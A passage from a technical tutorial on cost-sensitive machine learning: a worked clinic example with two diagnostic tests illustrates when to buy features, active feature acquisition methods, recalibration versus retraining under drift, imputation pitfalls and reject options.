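When the two errors cost the same, the clinic would send everyone home without test 2, so it should give test 2 to the people most likely to be ill. At a cost ratio of 10, it would treat everyone who is positive on test 1 even without test 2, so test 2 is more useful for the people it would otherwise send home. If the clinic lowered its threshold for the new ratio but kept its old testing rule, its cost would be 0.684, which is higher than if it stopped using test 2 altogether.

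The same calculation gives the best policy at every cost ratio, with a false positive still costing 1:

| Cost ratio | Who should get test 2 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.86 | Nobody |
| 0.86 to 5.7 | People positive on test 1 |
| 5.7 to 7.25 | Everyone |
| 7.25 to 88 | People negative on test 1 |
| Above 88 | Nobody |

The clinic should stop testing when a missed case becomes extremely expensive, because by then it treats everyone and a negative result is rarely reassuring enough to be worth the fee. Turney's rule about buying every useful test applies when both kinds of error become expensive relative to the test. At a ratio of 10, if both error costs rose by 80%, the test would be worth buying for everyone. ICET, which Turney built in 1995 and describes as the first learning system to handle both test fees and error costs, likewise responds only to their relative size, so halving every fee has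 the same effect as doubling every error cost.

### One set of features for everyone

Many organisations can't choose case by case, because a form or a data pipeline collects the same features for everybody. They need the single set with the lowest joint cost, the weighted sum of misclassification and acquisition costs, $\alpha\cdot MC+(1-\alpha)\cdot TC$. Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo find it without retraining:

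1. Train a model once, with every feature.
2. Hide one combination of features in a set of validation cases, run the model, and record the average misclassification cost and the price of the features that remain. Repeat for every combination.
3. Plot each combination as a point, with acquisition cost on the horizontal axis and misclassification cost on the vertical axis. Other models can go on the same chart.
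4. Slide a line up from the bottom left corner until it touches a point, and use that model with those features.

The slope of the line comes from the formula. Two points have the same joint cost when

$$\frac{MC_1-MC_2}{TC_1-TC_2}=-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

so equal weights give a slope of −1. As in ROC analysis, only points on the convex hull can ever be best, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

For the clinic at a ratio of 10, test 1 alone is at (0, 0.64) and both tests together are at (0.25, 0.28). The line between them has a slope of −1.44, so each unit spent on fees removes 1.44 units of error cost. If the clinic has to treat everyone alike, it should buy test 2. At equal error costs, the slope is −0.48, so the clinic should not buy test 2 because the fee exceeds the reduction in error cost. The same chart works for every value of $\alpha$, but a new price for one feature or a new cost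 ratio moves the points. The clinic can calculate their new positions with simple arithmetic if it has kept the number of false positives and false negatives for each combination of tests.

The best set of features can be very small. On the iris data, a support vector machine had its lowest joint cost with one of the four measurements, petal width. On a diabetes dataset where a missed case cost 200, a false alarm cost 50 and the eight features cost 96 in total, the best choice for the same type of model was to buy none of them.

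With $m$ features there are $2^m$ combinations, so Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo also tested a shortcut. It starts with all the features, tries removing each one, keeps the best result, and continues from there until none are left. This takes $m(m+1)/2+1$ evaluations, which for 16 features is 137 instead of 65,536. They compared three versions, which differ in what they minimise at each step, with a full search and with the same number of random combinations. The experiment used six datasets with 4 to 11 features, four types of model and five values of $\alpha$. The table gives the average joint cost. (The two rows are on different scales.)

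| Costs | Full search | Backward, by error cost | Backward, by acquisition cost | Backward, by joint cost | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prices equal, all errors equal | 0.240 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Random prices and error costs | 0.0200 | 0.0247 | 0.0241 | 0.0266 | 0.0300 |

With equal costs, the shortcut came within 8% of the full search. With unequal costs, the case that motivates the method, it was 20% to 33% worse. Removing features by joint cost did worst of the three versions when costs were unequal, even though joint cost is the quantity to be minimised. The removal that looks best at one step can rule out a better combination later.

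The full search may look better here than it would in use. No other method beat it in any of the 30 comparisons with equal costs. If Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo scored the choices on fresh cases, as they describe, the full search should sometimes have lost by chance, because it picks its winner from the largest number of noisy estimates. The datasets were also small, with at most 768 cases.

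A more serious problem is that hiding features gives accurate points only if the model handles missing features well. If the software filled in "negative" for test 2, the chart would put test 1 alone at (0, 2.00), and the clinic would believe that test 2 saved 1.72 per person when it really saves 0.36. It would overpay for features that it could do without. Each point should therefore come from a model that predicts properly from that subset of features, for example by averaging over the possible values of the missing ones.

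Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo mention a related check for a single case: compute the model's prediction for every possible value of the missing feature. If the prediction is always the same, the feature isn't worth buying at any price. In their iris example, all four measurements cost 20, but the total would have been only 15 if the model could identify the species without petal width.

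### Buying features one case at a time

The clinic's best policies test only some people. At a ratio of 10, testing only those who are negative on test 1 gives an average fee of 0.15 and an error cost of 0.336. Choosing people at random for the same average fee would raise the error cost to 0.424. *Active feature acquisition* aims for this kind of gain by choosing, for each case, which feature to buy next and when to stop.

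Researchers usually describe it as a sequential decision problem. The *state* is the set of features bought so far, with their values. The possible *actions* are to buy another feature or to stop and predict. Each purchase costs its price, and stopping costs the loss from the prediction. The lowest expected total from a given state is then

$$V(x_S)=\min\Bigl\{\min_i L(x_S,i),\ \min_a\bigl(c_a+E[V(x_S,x_a)]\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

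where $x_S$ holds the values bought so far and $c_a$ is the price of feature $a$. The first term is the cost of stopping now, and the second is the cost of buying the best next feature and continuing sensibly. A program can solve this by working backwards from the states in which nothing is left to buy, which is in effect how the clinic's table came about. But with 20 yes-or-no features, each of which can be positive, negative or not yet bought, there are already $3^{20}$ states, about 3.5 billion.

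An action may reveal several features at once. *Learning Source Acquisition Policies by Offline Planning* (2026) covers laboratory panels and database queries that return a group of features for one price. *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* covers tests that share only part of their cost, and counts the shared part once. A policy that priced every feature separately would overestimate the cost of the second test in a group.

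A *hard budget* sets a maximum for every case, while a *soft budget* puts a weight on cost and lets spending vary. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that, at the same average cost, the best soft-budget policy is never worse than the best hard-budget policy, because it can spend less on easy cases and more on difficult ones. At the clinic, a hard budget of 0.15 per person would be too small to buy test 2 for anyone, while an average of 0.15 per person is enough for the best policy in the table.

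Most methods also need training cases with every feature filled in. But hospital records often have test results mainly for people a doctor chose to test, and a test may be much more or less useful for those people than for everyone else.

### Looking one step ahead

The most common shortcut is to buy whichever feature reduces uncertainty about the class the most for its price. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty. For two classes, with a probability of illness $p$, it is

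$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. The *information gain* of a feature is the average amount by which entropy would fall after seeing its value. For someone positive on test 1, test 2 has an expected gain of 0.51 bits. For someone negative on test 1, who is already very likely to be healthy, it has a gain of 0.15 bits.

The one-step rule repeatedly buys the feature with the highest information gain per unit of cost, and stops when no remaining feature offers enough. To estimate the gains, some methods learn to generate plausible values for the missing features, and others train a network to predict the gain directly.

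When prices differ, this rule can lead to a poor choice even if the gains are exact. Suppose the budget is 4, feature A costs 1 and offers 0.3 bits, and feature B costs 4 and offers 1 bit. The program buys A because it has the better ratio, and then can't afford B. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) notes that unequal prices turn the budget into a knapsack constraint, as in the puzzle of filling a bag with items of different weights. With equal prices, the budget only limits how many features the program can buy.

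The rule also ignores features that are useful only in combination. Bingham (2026) proves in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* that a second feature can add more information about the class once the first is known. This happens even when the outcome is simply a sum of normally distributed features plus noise. If the features are independent within each class, as the clinic's tests are, a feature never adds more information because others are known. If prices are also equal and everyone's features are bought in the same order, a classic theorem guarantees that buying one feature at a time captures at least 63% of the most information that the same number of features could give.

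### Looking further ahead

*Reinforcement learning* is one way to plan several purchases ahead. The program works through the training cases many times, receives a penalty for each feature it buys and another for its prediction loss when it stops, and gradually changes its policy to lower the total. Because the final penalty arrives only after all the purchases, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Some versions add a reward after each purchase to make learning easier, but this can lead the program back to short-sighted choices.

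Other methods look ahead without reinforcement learning. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) considers whole sets of features at once:

1. Find training cases that resemble the current one in the features already known.
2. Use their labels and remaining values as a sample of what might be true of the current case.
3. For each candidate set of further features, estimate the prediction loss and add the weighted price of the set.
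4. If buying nothing has the lowest total, stop. Otherwise buy one feature from the best set and start again.

Because there are too many sets to check them all, the practical version, AACO, tries a random selection.

Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, limit the choice to a small library of feature sets built in advance. They add one set at a time, choosing the one that most improves the average result when each training case uses its best set in the library. They then randomly drop features from the chosen sets, add some new random sets, and repeat the search. For a new case, the program picks the set with the lowest total of estimated loss and the cost of its missing features, then acquires the least costly of those features. After seeing the value, it can switch to another set.

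### What AFABench found

Until recently, researchers tested these methods on different data with different predictors, and often compared hard-budget methods with soft-budget ones. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts representative methods of each type into one framework, with a shared predictor and separate tests for hard and soft budgets.

They also built a dataset, CUBE-NM, on which looking one step ahead should fail. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and has several blocks of ten features, of which only one block contains information about the class. A separate *context feature* shows which block that is, but reveals nothing about the class by itself. Its information gain is therefore zero, and the one-step rule searches through the blocks without buying it. A better policy pays for the context feature first and then searches only the right block. With no noise and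 equal prices, the average number of purchases needed to identify the class is

$$\text{one-step rule: }\frac{13(2n+1)}{16}\qquad\text{best policy: }\frac94+1\ \text{ if } n\ge 2$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks. With one block, the best policy doesn't need the context feature.

| Blocks | One-step rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 17.06 | 3.25 |

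(The running text of *AFABench* swaps the two policies' numbers for one and three blocks. The table follows its theorem.)

Learning the better policy was difficult in practice. Schütz and colleagues charted the purchases of four methods in the tests with five blocks and a hard budget. Only OL, a reinforcement learning method, learned to buy the context feature consistently, and it didn't always buy it first. JAFA, another reinforcement learning method, and AACO never bought it. AACO still outperformed the one-step methods, so looking ahead over sets of features helped even without the best first purchase.

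On real data, one-step methods were often among the best. With a soft budget, AACO clearly did better on data from an HIV drug trial and on images of clothing, while the reinforcement learning methods mostly did worse than AACO and their results varied widely from run to run. With a hard budget, acquiring the same features for everyone was among the best approaches on the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive-care data. These results suggest trying a fixed set and a one-step rule before anything more elaborate. The comparison may somewhat understate how well reinforcement learning can perform, because Schütz and colleagues gave each of these methods the same amount of training and mostly kept the settings from the original papers.

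The main experiments gave every feature the same price. A separate test used ten features and ten equally informative ones at twice the price, so there was never a reason to buy the expensive ones. Of the four methods tested, only OL avoided them at every budget. JAFA avoided them only at small budgets. AACO accounts for price when it chooses a set of features, but it picks which of them to buy first by expected loss alone, so it sometimes bought the expensive version.

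### Policies from 2026

Several newer methods try to combine the foresight of planning with the speed and stability of simpler training. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) learns backwards, first estimating the expected loss when one purchase remains, then using that to estimate the loss with two remaining, and so on up to the largest budget. The experiments use only equal prices, and the paper leaves unequal ones for future work.

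Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, use information that is available only during training. For each training case, a "teacher" program uses the true label and the values of all the features not yet acquired to rank those features by how much each would improve the prediction. A "student" network then learns to reproduce the ranking from only the features already acquired. On 560 patients with brain tumours, the student achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of acquiring every feature. It can't reproduce the ranking exactly, because much of the ranking depends on the label and the missing feature values. Meng and colleagues estimate that even a perfect student would match the teacher's first choice only about 30% to 50% of the time.

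A hospital or research team may also want a policy that people can read. Qu, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden*, study psychologists' daily surveys, in which every extra question tires the participants. They train a neural network to choose the questions. For each occasion, they then fit a small decision tree to its choices. In a simulation with eight occasions, one variable collected at the start showed which two of six questions would be useful for each person. Like the context feature in CUBE-NM, it did not help predict the outcome by itself. The lowest possible acquisition cost for collecting everything useful was 17. The network had a cost of 18.42 and an AUC of 0.969, and the trees had a cost of 18.47 and an AUC of 0.968. Each tree needed at most two checks to choose the day's questions, so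 a researcher could follow it on paper. The test was easy because there was a clear rule to discover and 4,000 training examples.

Bingham subtracts the price from the information gain instead of dividing by it. The program buys the feature with the highest value of

$$\text{information gain}-\lambda\times\text{price}$$

and stops when no affordable feature scores above zero. In 4,000 problems small enough to solve exactly, this one-step rule came very close to the best possible balance of information and price. Bingham then applied it to 202,971 hospital admissions with 21 possible conditions, using Medicare prices for the tests. With a limit of \$30 per patient, it spent 6.6% of the price of all the tests and reached a macro-F1, the average F1 score across the conditions, of 0.180. That is a low score in absolute terms, and Bingham can't calculate how far the policy is from the best one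 on a problem of this size.

Many cost-aware methods end up buying no features, which Bingham explains by the stopping rule. If $\lambda$ is too high, no feature is worth its price from the start. But $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between money and bits of information, and few people could say what a bit is worth to them, while a clinic is much more likely to be able to say what a missed case costs.

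### When prices change after training

Someone who inherits a policy needs to know whether it can use new prices without retraining. The price or risk of a test can also vary from patient to patient, and a clinic can't retrain the policy for each one. Turney mentions dyes for X-ray imaging that cause allergic reactions in some people, and blood tests whose price depends on the patient's age.

| Policy | What to do when prices change | What it counts as a loss |
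|---|---|---|
| Fixed set from a joint-cost chart | Move the points | Any error costs |
| One-step rules that estimate the gain separately, including Bingham's | Change the price in the score | Entropy |
| AACO | Change the price of each set | Cross-entropy, in AFABench |
| Library of feature sets | Change the price in the choice, and ideally rebuild the library | Usually cross-entropy |
| Meng and colleagues' student | Change which features are affordable | Squared error of the probabilities |
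| Reinforcement learning methods in AFABench | Retrain | Usually cross-entropy or another measure based on probabilities |
| Qu and colleagues' trees | Retrain the network and refit the trees | Cross-entropy |

The methods in the upper rows keep the information features provide separate from their cost. Reinforcement learning combines the two in its reward, so the trained policy still reflects the old prices. The library falls between these. The program chooses a set from it using current prices, but the library's sets were selected using the old ones, so a set that was too expensive then may be missing.

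AACO needs no training beyond the predictor's, so new prices take effect at once, but it has to search through sets of features again for every patient. Meng and colleagues measured 66 milliseconds per patient for AACO and 5.5 for their student. That difference hardly matters in a clinic but could matter for card payments. A faster version trains a network to copy AACO's choices, and that network has to be retrained when the prices change.

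*Measure Less, Know More* (2026) shows how much retraining can change a policy. Its program classifies images of handwritten digits by buying one pixel at a time, at prices from 0.25 to 2. When trained with the prices in its inputs and reward, the program paid an average of 0.56 per pixel for its first ten pixels, compared with 0.89 when trained without them. Training with the prices also made it more accurate for the same money when the budget was small, but this advantage disappeared with larger budgets.

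Meng and colleagues report that their student kept its accuracy when they shuffled the prices of the seven data sources for brain tumours. Its average accuracy across budgets changed only from 0.806 to 0.800, while that of the strongest competing method fell from 0.802 to 0.763. The student's accuracy held up because it ranks features without using their prices, then selects the highest-ranked one that fits the budget. It would therefore choose a feature priced at 4 over a slightly worse one priced at 1. It also cannot stop early, so it always uses as much of the budget as it can. That may be acceptable for someone with a fixed allowance per patient, but someone trying to minimise joint cost mainly needs to decide whether another feature is worth its price, and the student does not make that decision.

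### When error costs change

New error costs are a harder problem because most of these methods never used error costs. Bingham's rule measures entropy, BRiG-AFA and Qu and colleagues' network use cross-entropy (the loss behind the log score), and Meng and colleagues' teacher uses the Brier score. All of these reward better probabilities, regardless of the decisions that follow. AFABench weights classes by how common they are, not by the harm of misclassifying them. The 2013 joint-cost experiments are older and simpler, but they did vary the error costs.

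The clinic example shows that a policy trained for good probabilities may not buy the right tests at every cost ratio, even though a well-calibrated model can be used with any threshold. Test 2 provides 0.51 bits for people who are positive on test 1 and 0.15 bits for people who are negative, whatever errors cost. With a fee of 0.25, Bingham's rule gives test 2 to everyone if $\lambda$ is below 0.60, only to the positives if it is between 0.60 and 2.05, and to nobody if it is higher. At a cost ratio of 10, the best policy is to test only the negatives, which costs 0.486, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the rule do this. The best the rule can do is test everyone, which costs 0.53. If the clinic kept the $\lambda$ that was right at equal costs, it would pay 0.684.

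Weighting the classes doesn't solve this either. If the loss counted each ill person ten times, test 2 would appear to be worth 1.20 bits for a person who is positive on test 1 and 0.83 for one who is negative, so the rule would still test the positives first. This happens because entropy falls whenever the probabilities become sharper, even if the result doesn't change what the clinic does and so saves it no money.

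Replacing the information gain with the value formula from the start of this section fixes the problem, because the formula uses the actual error costs. The program needs calibrated probabilities for every subset of features and an estimate of how likely each missing value is. A one-step rule that generates plausible values already has most of this, as does AACO, which can use any loss. Both could then take new prices and error costs without retraining. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would have to be retrained with the new costs in its reward.

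But looking only one step ahead becomes riskier with real error costs. At equal error costs, one positive result on test 2 isn't enough to change the decision for someone who is negative on test 1. Suppose the clinic could repeat test 2, with independent errors, for 0.03 each time. Two positive results would raise the probability of illness to 0.85, which does change the decision. Testing everyone in this group once, and again after a positive result, would cost an average of 0.035 per person and save 0.045. The one-step rule would never select test 2, because its first use has no value by itself. That first use does have positive information gain, so a rule based on entropy could select it.

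This happens even though the tests are independent within each class. Bingham proves that returns in information always diminish under that condition, but the proof doesn't extend to costs. With a handful of tests, the clinic can avoid the problem by working backwards through every possible sequence, as the equation for $V$ describes. With more features, it can compare whole sets of purchases, as AACO does, replacing cross-entropy with the cost of the resulting decisions.

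## Adjusting the old model, retraining it or declining to predict

Once the clinic has settled which tests to buy and what its errors cost, it can adjust how it uses the inherited model, change the model itself, train a new one, or leave some cases to a person. The choice depends largely on whether the clinic has the original training data, new diagnoses, both, or neither.

### Reframing, revision and retraining

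In *Reframing in context*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish three ways of adapting to a new context. *Retraining* builds a new model. *Revision* patches or extends parts of the old one. *Reframing* keeps the old model and adapts its use to each context through its inputs, outputs or structure.

| Approach | What it needs | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Output reframing | A description of the context, sometimes labelled cases | Moving the threshold, recalibrating the scores |
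| Input reframing | Knowledge of how the inputs have shifted | Converting a new machine's readings to the old scale |
| Structural reframing | Access to the model's internals | Leaving test 2 out of a naive Bayes model |
| Revision | New labelled cases and a way to tell that the model no longer fits | Updating the weight on test 1 |
| Retraining on old data | The original training data | Training a model on test 1 alone |
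| Retraining on new data | Enough labelled cases from the new context | Training on this year's patients |

Their example of input reframing is a model that predicts whether people will buy ice cream. In one city most people buy it above 18°C, and in another above 25°C. Subtracting 7°C from the second city's temperatures lets the first city's model work there unchanged. For structural reframing, they describe a bank fraud detection method that keeps a decision tree's shape and the feature at each split, but recalculates the cut-off values for each new bank.

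Reframing doesn't require detecting a change first, because the clinic applies the threshold formula to today's costs whether or not they have changed. Revision, however, requires someone to decide that the model has become wrong enough to patch. It suits a changed relation between features and label, and it is easier with rules and linear models than with neural networks. Small patches may not be enough after a sudden change. In experiments on predicting time series, *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared updating a model slightly with each new observation against retraining it on a chosen amount of data from after the change. Retraining did as well or better, and the small updates were sometimes very unstable.

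Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that one advantage of input and output reframing is that the model's original validation still applies. This is true when only the threshold changes, but not when a feature disappears, because the developers validated the model on real test 2 results, not on the values the software fills in.

### What a versatile model costs

Reframing only works if the model contains the information the new context requires. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a model *versatile* if it captures more than its original context required. A classifier that outputs calibrated probabilities is more versatile than one that outputs only labels, because it works for any cost ratio rather than just one. A model of how the features and the label vary together is more versatile still, because the user can calculate the probability of the label from any subset of the features.

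For the clinic, the most versatile model is a table with the share of people in each of the eight combinations of illness, test 1 and test 2. Since the shares add up to 1, it takes seven numbers, compared with four for the scores alone. The clinic can use the seven numbers to calculate the right score when test 2 is unavailable, when the share of ill people changes, or when both happen. But with 20 yes-or-no features, the table would have about two million numbers, and no clinic has enough patients to estimate them. A naive Bayes model needs only 41, but it assumes that the features are independent among ill people and among healthy people.

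A versatile model also requires someone to foresee the changes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that some changes can't be anticipated or described by a few parameters, and that a suitable versatile model may be hard to design. Building one from the start makes sense for a developer who will supply many clinics or who expects prices and costs to keep changing. A clinic that inherits a finished model can only use the versatility already built into it.

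### The order of work

When features and costs change together, the steps should go in this order:

1. Settle which features each group of cases will have, using the new prices and error costs.
2. Hide the features that will be missing in labelled validation cases and fill the gaps as the software will, as in the masking audit.
3. Run the old model on these cases and recalibrate its scores against the known labels.
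4. If the share of positives has changed, correct the recalibrated scores for that.
5. Set the threshold from the error costs.

Suppose test 2 is unavailable and the software fills in "negative" for everyone, which costs the clinic 2.00 per person at a cost ratio of 10. People who are positive on test 1 get a score of 0.069, and everyone else gets 0.008. Recalibration replaces these scores with the share of each group that is actually ill, 0.40 and 0.067, which are the correct probabilities without test 2. The usual threshold of 1/11 then gives a cost of 0.64, the lowest possible with test 1 alone. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both achieve this because there are only two scores to correct. The clinic doesn't need new diagnoses, retraining or access to the model's internals.

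Recalibrating the model with test 2 still available would not have changed its scores or the cost of 2.00, because the model is already perfectly calibrated on complete cases.

How missing values are filled in for validation matters just as much. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* tests this in 600 simulated scenarios and in lung surgery records. It concludes that developers should use the same imputation method in training, validation and deployment when a model will run with missing values. This follows partly from the study's definition of bias, which is measured relative to validation with the deployed method. The more informative finding is how often the other methods, including some that statisticians normally recommend, gave misleading estimates.

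Many imputation methods use the outcome to help fill a gap, which is good practice when estimating how features relate to a disease. But it can make the old model look better than it would be in a clinic that can't run test 2. If the clinic filled in the most likely test 2 result given the diagnosis, every ill person would get a positive and every healthy person a negative, so the old model would appear to make no errors. Drawing the results at random with the right frequencies would give a cost of 0.28, which is correct only for a clinic with a working machine.

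If only some patients lack test 2, each pattern of missing results needs its own recalibration. A score of 0.069 should stay at 0.069 for a patient whose negative result is real, but become 0.40 for a patient whose negative result was filled in. A single recalibration for all patients would mix these two groups, as happens when filled-in results aren't marked.

This also affects a clinic that chooses to skip the test. At a cost ratio of 10, the best policy is to order test 2 only for people who are negative on test 1, for a total of 0.486 including fees. If the software silently filled in a negative test 2 result for everyone who is positive on test 1, the clinic would send them all home, and the total would be 1.85.

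The correction for class proportions has to come after recalibration because its formula assumes that the old scores were right. If an outbreak raises the share of ill people to 30% while test 2 is missing, the correction raises the recalibrated score of 0.067 to 0.109. That is above the treatment threshold of 1/11, so the clinic should treat everyone as ill, at a cost of 0.70. If the clinic corrected the filled-in scores directly, it would still follow test 1, at a cost of 0.81.

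The number of validation cases needed depends on how close the probabilities are to the threshold. Here the probability of 0.067 is fairly close to the threshold of 0.091. With 200 cases, the estimate has about a one in six chance of falling above the threshold, which would lead the clinic to treat everyone as ill, at an error cost of 0.80. With 1,000 cases, the chance is about 1%.

### Scores that recalibration can't repair

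By luck, the clinic's filled-in scores still separated patients who were positive on test 1 from those who were negative. A decision tree trained for accuracy might not do that. It would predict "healthy" after a negative test 2 whatever test 1 showed, so the learning algorithm might well prune the split on test 1 from that branch. If test 2 were then filled in as "negative", every patient would get the same score of 0.027. Recalibration would raise the score to 0.20, the clinic would treat everyone as ill, and the cost would be 0.80. That is much lower than 2.00, but the score would no longer contain any information from test 1.

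Imputation can also put the scores in the wrong order. Suppose the software copies each missing test 2 result from a randomly chosen past patient. Someone who is negative on test 1 and is assigned a positive result on test 2 gets a score of 0.391, although their real probability is 0.067. Someone who is positive on test 1 and is assigned a negative result gets 0.069, although their real probability is 0.40. Isotonic regression can't reverse that order, so it pools the two groups at 0.285. This raises the cost only slightly at a cost ratio of 10, from 0.64 to 0.68, but at a ratio of 3 it raises the cost from 0.36 to 0.47. Replacing each distinct score with its observed frequency could undo the reversal here, but only because there are four scores and plenty of cases for each.

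Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest a remedy between recalibration and retraining, which is to group cases with similar features and recalibrate within each group. If the clinic recalibrated the pruned tree separately for each test 1 result, it would recover the probabilities 0.40 and 0.067 and the cost of 0.64. In a case this small, that amounts to training a new model on test 1. With many features, the method keeps most of what the old model learned with little work, although in their experiments on hate speech it gained less than further training did.

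They also show how to estimate beforehand whether the extra work is worthwhile. Take all the cases with one score. Let $c$ be the share of them that is positive, $p^*$ the threshold, and $V$ the variance of their true probabilities, which can be estimated by comparing groups with different features. The most that a perfect model could save per case, beyond recalibration, is

$$\tfrac12\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\left(\sqrt{V+(c-p^*)^2}-\lvert c-p^*\rvert\right)$$

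For the pruned tree, the upper limit is 0.48 and the lower limit is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate, which gives 0.24, while the real saving is 0.16. In their experiments, such estimates explained about half of the variation in how much further training improved on recalibration. AUC, the Brier score and the usual calibration measures explained a tenth or less. The formula also shows that mixed groups matter most when their average is close to the threshold.

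### When the old labels no longer apply

Recalibration on old records assumes that the features still relate to the illness as they did when the records were collected. Suppose a new variant of the illness makes test 1 less sensitive, so that it catches 40% of ill people instead of 80%. Without test 2, the probability of illness is now 0.25 after a positive test 1 and 0.176 after a negative one. Both are above the threshold of 1/11, so the clinic should treat everyone as ill, at a cost of 0.80. The old validation records still give probabilities of 0.40 and 0.067, so a clinic that relied on them would treat only those who test positive as ill, at a cost of 1.44.

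A clinic can't detect this from new patients without diagnoses. The share who are positive on test 1 falls from 40% to 32%, but it would also fall to 32% if test 1 worked as before and only 4% of people were ill. A clinic that assumed the latter and corrected for the class proportions would estimate the risk of illness after a negative test 1 at about 1%, when it is actually nearly 18%.

The clinic can quickly tell whether the old or the new relation holds from some new diagnoses, provided that they include people it would have sent home. Among 100 people who are negative on test 1, the old relation predicts about 7 ill and the new one about 18. Recalibrating the model on the new diagnoses may be enough. It works in this example because a positive test 1 still means a higher risk than a negative one. If the change had reversed the risk order of many patients, or if a feature the old model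 ignored had become useful, the clinic would have to revise or retrain the model.

### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for handling an old model, using 1.35 million loans, of which about 20% defaulted. They trained XGBoost on the loans issued before 2010 and applied it to each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The first policy left the model unchanged. The second used isotonic regression to recalibrate it every year on the previous year's loans. The third retrained it every year on the previous three years' loans. The fourth recalibrated or retrained it only when the features had shifted enough, depending on the size of the shift and the model's recent results.

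Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. The last column uses assumed costs of 1 per recalibration and 5 per retraining.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 45 |
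| Act when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error by about a quarter and, as expected, left the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged. Retraining improved the ranking, but its calibration was hardly better than that of recalibration, which cost a fifth as much. So recalibration gives a lender most of the available improvement if the ranking is still good, but only changing the model will help if the ranking has deteriorated.

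Rahman and Tabassum report that the triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. At their prices that comes to 7, not the 12 in their table. The difference equals the price of one retraining, so they may have counted training the first model. Even at 12, the policy achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC for roughly a quarter of the price, but its calibration was little better than with no action. A variant with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of only 0.026, so the extra recalibration seems to have done harm. Results also varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no action, although the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily because there are only nine years to compare. They suspect that a flexible calibration curve follows the noise in each year's data.

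Their result for the triggered policy is probably optimistic because they picked its trigger levels by trying many settings on the same nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. Loans can also take years to default, so some of the previous year's outcomes would still be unknown at each yearly update. The gain from retraining may come partly from larger training sets as well as from more recent data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

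*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found a similar pattern over days instead of years, in models that predict whether people will click on an ad. Calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training, and for one training date the models' bias changed direction within days. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped miscalibrated models but sometimes harmed well-calibrated ones. Checking calibration before deciding whether to recalibrate is therefore better than following a fixed schedule.

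The penalties of 5 and 1 aren't based on what a bad loan costs, so the table can't show which policy a lender should choose. The clinic can compare its options because its costs are measured in false alarms. Once test 2 is gone, recalibration saves the equivalent of 1.36 false alarms per person. If the work costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the savings cover it after about 735 patients. Retraining at five times that cost would save nothing more, because recalibration already lowers the average cost to 0.64 per person.

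### When it pays to decline

The clinic can also decline to classify some patients and refer them to a specialist. Researchers call this a *reject option* or *selective prediction*, and the share of cases that the model decides is its *coverage*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. *Ambiguity* means that the features don't determine the class well enough, for instance because an important one is missing. *Novelty* means that the case is unlike anything in the training data. Checks for both can be added to an existing model. A filter for novel cases can run before the model, while a check for ambiguity usually relies on the model's scores.

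Declining has a cost $r$, which includes the specialist's time, the delay and any errors that the specialist makes. According to the general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), it pays to decline when the expected cost of the best available decision is higher than $r$. With two classes and no cost for correct decisions, that means declining when

$$\frac{r}{C_{FN}}<p<1-\frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

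If both errors cost 1, the limits are $r$ and $1-r$. This is *Chow's rule*, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) derives by combining two ordinary cost thresholds. The rule allows declining only if $r$ is below 0.5. At the clinic, where one error costs 1 and the other costs 10, declining can lower the expected cost if $r$ is below about 0.91.

Suppose a referral costs 0.5. The clinic should then refer anyone whose probability of illness is between 0.05 and 0.5. The table gives the cost per person, excluding the fee for test 2.

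| Model | No referrals | Referrals at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 0.28 | 0.226 |
| Test 2 missing, recalibrated | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Test 2 missing, filled in as negative | 2.00 | 0.60 |

With both tests, the clinic refers the people whose results disagree, about a third of the total. Without test 2, the clinic refers everyone under the recalibrated model, because neither predicted probability (0.40 or 0.067) is extreme enough at these costs to decide without a referral. Under the uncalibrated model, it refers the people who are positive on test 1 and sends the rest home, based on predictions made with high confidence. The referrals prevent that model's worst errors, but its average cost per patient is still 0.60, compared with 0.50 for referring everyone without a model.

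Referrals also change the best use of test 2. The clinic should immediately refer people who are positive on test 1, buy test 2 for the others, and refer those who are positive on that. This lowers its best total, including fees, from 0.486 to 0.436.

### The value of a model that may decline

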